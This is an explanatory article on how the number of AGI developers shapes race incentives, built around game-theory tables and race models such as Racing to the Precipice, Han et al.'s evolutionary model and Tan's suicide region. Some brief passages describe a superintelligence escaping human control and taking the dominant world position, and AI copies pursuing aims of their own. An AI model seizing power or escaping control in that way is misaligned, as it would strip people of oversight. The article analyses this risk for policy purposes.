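# How the number of AGI systems and developers affects incentives and coordination

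## What it means to have one, several or many AGI systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people. A superintelligence would outdo the best people in nearly every field. Nobody knows when either will arrive. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 experts in 2023, and the answers implied a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that expected timelines have shortened quickly in recent years; many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few maintain that it already exists.

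Several frontier developers (the companies or state projects that build the most capable AI systems of their time) are working towards AGI at once. If a developer spends longer testing a system, a close competitor can take the lead, while a developer that nobody can overtake gives up much less by waiting. The number of developers also affects how easily they can agree on rules and how easily anyone can detect violations.

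### What there is to count

The phrase "many AGIs" can refer to many models, copies, developers, states with authority over those developers, or independent centres of power. A model is the large file of numbers that training produces, which determines how the system responds. A copy is one running instance of that file, and a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. An independent centre of power is a party that no other party can overrule.

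The numbers of AGI copies, models and companies can easily differ. If a million copies of AGI are running, one company might own them all, and they might all be copies of one model. Or ten companies might each run a hundred thousand copies of their own model.

| Configuration | Models | Running copies | Owners | Centres of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs one model | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
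| Ten companies each run their own model | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten companies all run the same model | 1 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten companies each run their own model, and one government can overrule them all | 10 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1 |

The single owner in the first row sets the pace of development alone. If it wants three more months of testing before the next model, it loses three months of revenue, but no rival passes it. A company in the second row could lose its position by waiting that long, so it has to guess what the nine others will do. All ten would have to sign an agreement to slow down, and each would have reason to watch the others. The third row has the same rivalry as the second, but a flaw in the model would be present in all million copies. In the fourth row, a government can set the pace by order, at least as long as no other state has AGI.

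The last column assumes that owners control their systems. If the copies pursued aims of their own, the count would depend on those aims. A million copies might act as a single power if they shared one aim, or as many powers if their aims had drifted apart. If general capability arose from many narrower agents working together, a possibility known as patchwork AGI, there might be no distinct system to count.

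Published counts of AGI projects rarely show how many could refuse a demand from a government or a stronger competitor. For example, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Seth Baum that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. Rendall and colleagues also warn that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that present measures of what a system can do are imprecise. Two states could therefore look at the same facts, disagree about which is stronger, and both expect to win a confrontation.

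### One power, several powers and the singleton

An outcome is unipolar when one dominant power shapes the future, and multipolar when several do and none can overrule the rest. The power may be an AI, a company or a state. The terms come from international relations, where a world is unipolar if a single state has far more power than any other. Many scholars say the United States held this position in the 1990s. Such a state still cannot dictate to everyone else, but writers on AI often use "unipolar" to mean a stronger kind of dominance.

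In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) calls the strong version a "singleton", meaning a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's possible singletons include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine and a moral code that enforces itself. If the code's followers favour one another over non-followers and can detect breaches, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. But a world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

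A singleton can contain many kinds of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. It might enforce only a few background conditions and be almost undetectable in daily life. "One" refers only to the top level, so a world with billions of AI systems and thousands of owners would still be a singleton if one agency could overrule them all. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, but he writes that they could still be good, bad or neutral.

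Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) contrasts a singleton with a multipolar scenario. *Superintelligence 17*, Katja Grace's summary for her online reading group on the book, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single agent takes over the world. Such a scenario may arise on its own, or people may create it deliberately for safety. Grace notes that predicting what happens in it requires information about how the agents interact, which is not needed for a singleton scenario. A multipolar world may not last, and the essay *Paths to singleton* reserves the term "stable multipolar outcome" for one that does.

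The usual explanation of how one power could come to dominate a multipolar world is that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In the discussion under Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as an example, since a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. How large a lead must be to be decisive evidently depends a good deal on the condition of the other side.

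The importance of a lag (the time by which one developer or system trails another) depends partly on how fast systems improve. A six-month lag matters little if they improve slowly. It could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to build more capable successors (recursive self-improvement), because the leader might be the equivalent of many years ahead by the time the second developer's systems could do the same.

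Much of the incentive to race comes from the prospect of a decisive advantage. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that an actor races when it makes decisions about frontier AI mainly to speed up its own work and reach AGI before others. They add that losing the race would be much less frightening if AGI gave nobody a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might use superintelligence to put itself above all others, but that a superintelligence outside human control might take that position itself. A race between two states can therefore, in principle, end in a unipolar world ruled by an AI rather than by either state.

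### Two games

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written by three researchers then at OpenAI, describes safety under competition as a collective action problem. All the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest to defect. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

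Two different games fit this description. Suppose developers A and B can each be careful or hurry. In each cell below, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A hurries** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by hurrying and 3 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 1 by hurrying and 0 by being careful. So A hurries whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had been careful. Both hurrying is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

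Now lower a single payoff. A developer that hurries past a careful rival gets 2 instead of 4.

| Coordination game | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A hurries** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both hurry. A developer that switched alone would get 2 instead of 3 in the first, and 0 instead of 1 in the second. Each developer therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this version a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

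Askell and colleagues compare expected payoffs to show when trust in B makes it rational for A to be careful. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B being careful. In the coordination game, being careful has the higher expected payoff for A when 3*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which holds when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is 3*p* > 4*p* + (1 − *p*), but the right-hand side is always larger by 1, so no amount of trust makes it rational for A to be careful.

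This is why it matters whether developers are in a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination game, a promise to be careful can be enough if it is believable, because it moves *p* past the threshold and each side then has its own reason to keep its word. But a developer that secretly plans to hurry still gains if its rival is careful (2 instead of 1), so it has a motive to promise falsely. In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by breaking even a promise that everyone believes, so the payoffs have to change. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any developer that hurries. Hurrying then yields 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a hurrying one, while being careful yields 3 and 0. Being careful is now the better choice in both cases, provided that the regulator can see who hurried and can collect the penalty.

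The number of players matters even in the easier game. This example uses the payoffs in the second table and assumes that one hurrying rival spoils the outcome for every careful developer, and that each rival independently has a 90% chance of being careful. With one rival, being careful is the better choice. With six, the chance that all of them are careful is 53%, just above the threshold at which care is worthwhile. With seven, it falls to 48%, and a developer does better to hurry even if it would prefer that everyone be careful. The exact turning point is not meaningful, because real developers do not decide independently and one lapse may not ruin everything. Rendall and colleagues raise a related worry about honest disagreement over what is safe, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome for all.

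Repeated interaction, by contrast, makes cooperation easier. A developer that rushes can expect the others to retaliate later, so a prisoner's dilemma comes to resemble a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues therefore think that one-shot games tend to make the outlook seem worse than it is. They add that if AI advances too fast for regulation and liability to keep up, developing it may be more like a one-shot game.

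The kind of risk involved is one thing that could turn the 4 in the first table into the 2 in the second. Private risk falls only on the developer that took it, as when a faulty product ruins the company that sold it. Shared risk falls on everyone, and the main examples are war and the loss of human control over AI. A developer that believes hurrying might destroy the winner along with the losers will value winning less. The bad equilibrium remains, though, because a developer that expects its rival to run the risk anyway may see little to gain from holding back alone.

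A commitment is a promise whose maker has ensured that breaking it would be impossible or harmful to them. OpenAI stated in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Breaking that promise would do some harm to OpenAI's reputation, but how binding it is depends on who judges when the condition is met. Verification is checking that another party is keeping an agreement. It is hard here because care comes in degrees, and Askell and colleagues point out that without clear terms there may be no bright line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

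### What kinds of evidence exist

No researcher has observed rivals competing with systems that everyone accepts as AGI, so all the evidence is indirect. Formal models extend the two tables to more players, uncertain capabilities and choices over time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, treats AGI as a financial asset whose range of possible values widens as systems improve themselves. It matches each observed feature of the present race to a parameter or structural choice in the model, and its conclusions can be no better than those matches. Arguments like Bostrom's cover possibilities that nobody knows how to quantify, which makes them hard to test. Researchers have also studied people in laboratory games and crisis exercises, where the behaviour is real but the stakes are small, and have set AI agents to bargain and compete with one another, though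 these agents are weaker than AGI. The remaining evidence is what companies have done under competition and what states did in earlier contests over dangerous technology. The stakes in those cases were real, but the usual comparison is with nuclear weapons, which do not design their own successors as AGI systems might.

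## Models of how the number of competitors affects safety

The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game take their payoffs as given, whereas race models derive them from assumptions about how a developer gets ahead, what winning is worth and how much risk rushing adds. In most race models, safety falls as more competitors join. How far it falls, and in a few cases whether it falls at all, depends on assumptions that may not hold for AGI.

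### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In it, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

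A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are almost equally capable and a small cut in safety can decide the race, but when μ is large, the most skilled team usually wins anyway.

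Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain is ε*es*/μ.
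- If it was going to win in any case, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If μ = *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80%.

Adding teams reduces the expected harm to a team from cutting its own safety, because its carelessness harms it only if it wins, and it wins less often in a larger field. A small safety cut of ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has.

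### What rivals know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues then let each team know its own capability, but nobody else's. A weak team takes more risk than a strong one, because it rarely wins and so has little to lose by being careless. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. With μ = *e* = 1, this is *x*/*n*. The strongest possible team, with *x* = 1, chooses 1/*n*, as every team did when none knew any team's capability, and all weaker teams choose less. The better of two teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 67%.

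If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two teams matter. Suppose that *e* = 1, the leader's capability is 0.8 and the runner-up's is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, its score would be 0.3, and the runner-up could beat it with any safety below 0.3. The runner-up would do so, because a nearly 30% chance of success is better than the nothing it gets from losing. The leader is secure only when its safety is down to 0.2, the size of its lead, because the runner-up would then have to drop every precaution just to draw level. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*. With μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the leader tends to choose a lower safety when there are more teams.

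The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| μ | *e* | Teams | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength. The difference is largest for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, which face no risk if they know nothing but a 56% risk if each knows only its own strength (private information). Full information can be either safer or more dangerous than private information, depending on enmity and on how much skill matters.

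Adding teams also raises the risk in every row. It lowers the risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the formula gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

The result about information needs care when applied to developers today. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was close to reality, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which methods would lead to it. Developers now publish test scores for their models, so they know much more about how they compare. Hiding the scores might not help, because secrecy undermines the trust that agreements need, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

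In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later compared the same three kinds of information in a model of races between states. They found that revealing capabilities can make a race either safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to cut corners. Races were also usually more dangerous when a small lead gave a large advantage.

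### Races in which developers copy success

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* calculate their best choice and play once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. A strategy spreads if it earns more than the others in the current population, even if everyone would be better off with a different one.

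The race lasts *W* rounds. In each round the competitors share a market worth *b*, and the first to finish the race takes a prize *B*. A safe developer pays a cost *c* in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and moves at a higher speed *s*, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. If it is unsafe throughout, it has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its earnings, a risk that falls only on that developer. There is also a chance in each round that someone discovers its unsafe conduct, in which case it earns nothing that round.

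Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than what developers earn from the market during the race. Two safe developers each get half the prize, or *B*/2*W* per round. Two unsafe developers also get half each, but they get it *s* times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − *p*, so they average *s*(1 − *p*)*B*/2*W* per round. Developers as a group therefore do better when all are safe if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

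Whether safe conduct spreads is another matter. A safe developer that meets an unsafe one gets almost nothing, while its rival takes the whole prize. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, the safe strategy earns more only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%:

| Probability of disaster if always unsafe | Best for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
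|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% ("innovation zone") | Everyone unsafe | Unsafe conduct | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% ("dilemma zone") | Everyone safe | Unsafe conduct | Beneficial |
| Above 78% ("compliance zone") | Everyone safe | Safe conduct | Little or none |

The upper threshold rises with the number of developers in each race, because a larger group is more likely to contain an unsafe developer, and one is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. For *N* developers the threshold is 1 − 1/(*N H s*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. With five developers it reaches 94%. The lower threshold stays at 33% because it is based on a comparison of groups in which everyone behaves alike, so the dilemma zone for five developers runs from 33% to 94%.

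The claim that regulation does harm below 33% depends on Han and colleagues' measure of welfare as the developers' average payoff. The model does not include the public. A regulator that also counted losses to other people would want safety enforced at lower levels of risk. In a version of the model in the paper's supplement, a disaster also destroys some or all of a safe rival's earnings, and the thresholds for short races do not change. But this is a weak test of shared risk, because a safe developer that has lost a short race to an unsafe one has almost no earnings for a disaster to destroy.

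Retaliation achieves little in a short race. The conditional developer becomes unsafe once it discovers, after the first round, that its rival is unsafe, but by then the rival is ahead and stays there. Repeated dealings can therefore support cooperation, as Askell and colleagues hope, only if the race is long enough for retaliation to hurt the unsafe developer.

In a long race the prize is so remote that earnings per round decide what spreads, and monitoring has a large influence on them. Take a market worth 4, a safety cost of 1, a speed of 1.5 for unsafe developers and a 60% chance of detection in each round. The payoffs per round, before allowing for disasters, are as follows:

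| A long race with 60% detection | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer earns** | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| **Unsafe developer earns** | 0.96 | 1.28 |

Each developer does better by being safe whatever its rival does, so safe conduct spreads. But two unsafe developers would each earn 1.28 instead of 1 before accounting for the risk of disaster, so both would be better off if that risk is below 22%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such a case, for example by monitoring less. This conclusion is again based only on the developers' payoffs.

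Conditional developers do better in long races and help keep unsafe conduct rare. This result is probably too favourable to them, because the paper's payoff table applies the disaster risk to a developer that is always unsafe but not to a conditional developer that has turned unsafe in response to its rival.

A race of this type can be a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game, depending on the risk. Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, calculated the equilibria of a two-company race that people played in their study. If being unsafe throughout carries less than a 51.5% risk, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe. The payoffs imply that both would be better off safe once the risk exceeds about 13%, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma between those two levels. From 51.5% to 92.1%, it is a coordination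 game with one safe and one unsafe equilibrium. Above 92.1%, only the safe equilibrium remains. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends this race to larger groups, with language models as players.

A developer's belief about the danger may therefore matter as much as the number of its rivals. If two companies both think the risk is 40%, promises alone cannot get them to act safely, but promises might be enough if both came to think the risk was 60%.

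### If there is no single prize

Both models assume that somebody wins and that winning is very valuable. An essay in Lawfare, an outlet on national security law, objects that competition in AI has no finish line. Rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer new knowledge, so a developer that races ahead often speeds them up too. AI products also have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep a market, such as people joining a social network because their friends are on it.

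If the essay is right, the models still apply, but with different parameter values. Enmity, in Armstrong and colleagues' sense, is lower for a developer that can still do good business after coming second. With μ = 1 and no information, lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk for five teams from 80% to 60%. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) showed that a pledge by the eventual winner to give away part of its profits affects the teams' choices in exactly the same way as lower enmity. In Han and colleagues' model, competition without a finish line is closer to the long race, where unsafe conduct is much less common.

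Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, made the advantage of arriving first adjustable. Each developer in Gan's model chooses what share of its computing power goes into capability research. A larger share makes it arrive sooner. An early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it, and the losers keep businesses of some value. A catastrophe would destroy everything for everyone. Gan set the probability of catastrophe with three developers at 75%, a figure taken from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons between cases are informative:

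| Case | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 53% |
| Three developers | 75% |
| Four or five developers | 81% |
| Three developers, each month's lead counts half as much | 49% |
| Three developers, prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half | 49% |
| Three developers, arriving early gives no advantage | 12% |

Going from three developers to two reduces the risk by about as much as halving the effect of a month's lead. The figures for four and five developers are the same because in both cases developers put 95% of their computing power, the most the model allows, into capability research and the other 5% into safety.

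This calculation holds the industry's total hazard constant at any given pace. Each of four developers therefore adds a quarter of the hazard, while each of two adds half, so each developer has less reason to be careful as the number grows. Gan also tried the more natural assumption that every developer's system carries a fixed hazard. Under that assumption, the commercial pressure on each developer peaks at three developers and then declines, so individual developers may slow down as others join. Total risk still rises from one developer to five, because more systems could cause the catastrophe. Gan calculated this for particular parameter values and offers no general proof.

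The finding that more competitors means less safety can survive a smaller prize and a less decisive lead, although both reduce the danger considerably. It can even survive when arriving early gives no advantage, because a developer with its own separate system takes into account only part of the hazard that its speed adds. In Gan's main calculation, that part shrinks as more developers join. The effect of numbers disappears in the extreme case where every developer publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and each developer's research advances all the others equally, so each takes into account all the hazard that its research adds. As a result, the developers in Gan's model slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real publication is late and incomplete, which restores part of the advantage of being first.

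### If safety does not always cost speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) derives the trade-off from a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger share of the total on speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect the arrival of AGI to make them worse off.

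Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that it raises the risk on one side of the critical size and lowers it on the other. A faster race is not necessarily more dangerous if firms have enough resources for both speed and safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. There is danger only while the leading system is more capable than current safety knowledge can handle, and this safe limit rises over time. In one equilibrium, two firms with equal capabilities both pause if they are slightly beyond the limit and both race if they are well beyond it. Faster safety progress and a greater hazard both make pausing easier to sustain. But the equilibrium in which both firms race still exists even when safety research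 moves nearly as fast as full-speed development. Because the model has only two firms, it cannot show how a third would affect these pauses.

Safety may also help a company win customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled one company that provides a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses money or reputation. An agency can reduce such accidents by paying for more safety training, but each extra batch of training data helps less than the one before.

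A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Each firm counts this business as a gain, although it is a loss to the others. Tsoy found that competing firms therefore generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Similarly, firms in Gan's model over-race for a prize because part of what each one gains comes at a rival's expense.

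The provider of the language model is in a different position because its safety work benefits all the firms, but it has to bargain with each of them over fees and cannot collect the whole benefit. It may therefore invest too little in safety. This matters for AGI because frontier developers are more like the provider than like the travel agencies.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can lead firms to release AI systems too early or too late. When being first is an advantage, firms may release too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms can also learn from a rival's accidents, so each may wait for another to go first, and too few may enter the market.

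Competition can therefore raise or lower spending on safety, depending on who benefits from that spending. Tsoy's model covers accidents such as toxic or unqualified answers and explicitly excludes catastrophes. Customers can notice toxic answers and switch to another developer, but they are less able to judge whether a developer could keep control of a much more capable system. The same competition might well make a developer spend more on preventing toxic answers and less on making sure it can control its systems.

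### If the competitors are unequal

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ in capability only by chance, but the version with full information still shows why a large lead can help. The leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams, so a leader that is ahead by at least *e* can take every precaution and still win. Adding several weak competitors doesn't change the leader's safety, but adding one strong competitor could remove most of it. When capabilities are unequal and known, the number of developers is therefore a poor guide to the danger unless one also knows how close the second is to the first.

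*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker one is far from capable, the weaker state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If they are highly hostile and the weaker state is more capable than that, it may take the risk while it is still behind. Hostility and a narrow gap increase the danger for much the same reasons as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

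Companies also differ in how many rivals they have. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) placed Han and colleagues' safe and unsafe developers on networks, where each developer competed with its neighbours and copied the successful ones. On a square grid, where every developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as when everyone competed with everyone. On scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe conduct became much less common. The dilemma zone shrank in short races but did not disappear, and in long races hardly any regulation was necessary.

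The researchers then made the most connected developers always act safely. In short races, this shifted many others towards safety, and where the danger was low, useful risk-taking declined only gradually. In long races with 1,000 developers, making a single highly connected developer safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, including in cases where developers would have earned more by taking risks.

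The benefit of a hub depends on how the model measures success. The model adds up a developer's earnings from all its races, so a hub becomes rich and many others copy it. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided earnings by the number of rivals, the results returned to nearly those of the square grid. A hub therefore represents a company that profits from competing in many separate markets, rather than one with the best system in a single race. The handful of developers at the frontier of AI all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population, where the dilemma remained, more than a network of 1,000 firms with a few hubs.

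## Models in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor

War and the loss of human control over AGI are risks that all developers share, so even a selfish developer has a stake in the others' safety and gains if they slow down. But its own caution protects it less than it would against a risk that only it faced, because another developer's mistake can still destroy it. It may therefore still prefer to take the risk.

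Three recent models include both effects but give quite different results on whether greater danger makes rivals hold back. The results differ mostly because the models are based on different assumptions about what a rival will do if one side waits.

### Weighing the prize against the shared loss

The simplest of the three models comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose, once and simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. It gets *A*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates,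 both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Suppose that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. Accelerating then raises a country's chance of being first by 25 percentage points, whatever its rival does. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so accelerating brings an expected gain of 2, before the shared loss. The payoffs to one country are as follows:

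| What the two countries do | Shared loss of 1 | Shared loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay at baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| It stays at baseline alone | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

With a shared loss of 1, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a loss of 3, a country whose rival stays at baseline does better by staying there too (6 instead of 5), and the game becomes a coordination game. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game when it is smaller. In this example, the game changes at a loss of 2.

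A country whose rival is already accelerating still gains 2 by accelerating too, however large the loss from a catastrophe. It therefore remains an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate.

As before, let *p* be the chance that the rival is careful, which here means staying at baseline. Accelerating always brings the gain of 2, but it adds to the danger only if the rival stays at baseline. A country should therefore hold back when *p* × *c* is more than 2, where *c* is the shared loss. If the loss is 3, *p* must be more than about 67%. If the loss is 10, *p* must be more than 20%.

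For this reason, Abraham and colleagues think it matters whether the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each side knows about it, knows that the other knows, and so on. Suppose both governments privately conclude that the loss would be 3, but each believes the other puts it at 1. Each expects the other to accelerate, so both accelerate, although neither would if it knew what the other thought. Secret risk assessments can't solve this problem, even if both governments have correct ones. Each country also needs a way to verify what the other is doing. The game assumes that both sides see the same risks and rewards, so it doesn't cover a real disagreement about how dangerous AGI is.

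Abraham and colleagues also model the choice over many rounds, and AGI may or may not arrive in each one. In rounds without AGI, the countries earn ordinary returns from their progress. If the shared loss is 1, a country that accelerates alone gains a net 1 when AGI arrives. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the careful pace can be an equilibrium if it earns at least 0.11 more than accelerating alone in each round without AGI. With a 50% chance, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint is therefore likely to be hardest to maintain when both countries think AGI is close.

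### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In the model, two players can each deploy an AGI. Its chance of being safe is 1 − *e*^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research, λ is the rate of learning and *e* is about 2.718. Each further year of research helps less than the one before. If one year gives a 50% chance of safety, two years give 75% and three give 88%.

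The first player to deploy pays a cost *I* and gets the AGI's value *V* if the system is safe. The other player gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both lose *D*. Suppose that *I* is 10, *V* is 60, *D* is 100 and the second player gets nothing:

| Safety research before deployment | Chance of safety | Expected payoff to the player that deploys | Expected payoff to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
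| 1 year | 50% | −30 | −50 |
| 2 years | 75% | 10 | −25 |
| 3 years | 88% | 30 | −12.5 |

After one year of research, a player that deploys expects to lose 30, so it would rather that nobody deployed. But it expects to lose 50 if its rival deploys, so it deploys first. The suicide region is the range of AGI values for which deploying makes a player worse off on average, but letting the rival deploy would be even worse. After one year, this region runs from 20 to 120. Below 20, the prize does not cover the cost of deploying. Above 120, the prize justifies the danger even for a player with no rival.

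If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the lower limit would stay at 20 and the upper limit would rise to 220. The lower limit depends only on the difference between going first and going second, and *D* cancels out of that difference. A worse catastrophe therefore makes the suicide region larger without making either player more patient.

Both players would gain by waiting until the third year, but under the formulas, the wait would end much sooner. If AGI is worth 60, going first becomes better than going second once the chance of safety passes one in six, which happens after about three months.

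Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that doesn't launch a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so it compares the gamble of striking with a payoff of about zero for holding back. With the numbers above, and a 50% chance that a strike succeeds, striking first would be worthwhile only if the prize exceeded 120. That threshold rises with the destruction a failed strike would cause. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that a player that holds back gets its rival's AGI instead of peace.

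The result depends on this assumption. In the terms of the RAND example, it sets *p*, the chance that the rival holds back, to zero, so no shared loss is large enough to change the decision. If *p* were just 1%, a loss above 200 would be enough. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since the RAND game describes a choice made before the race starts, while his describes a race already under way. He also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment and leaves the best time to deploy for later research, so neither player can slow down and see whether the other follows.

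The same caution applies to Tan's prediction about "warning shots", disasters that fall short of a global catastrophe. In the model, a warning shot makes both players fear a catastrophe more but does not slow them down unless it leads governments to change the payoffs for winning or failing. In practice, it might also convince each side that the other had become more cautious, which would raise *p*.

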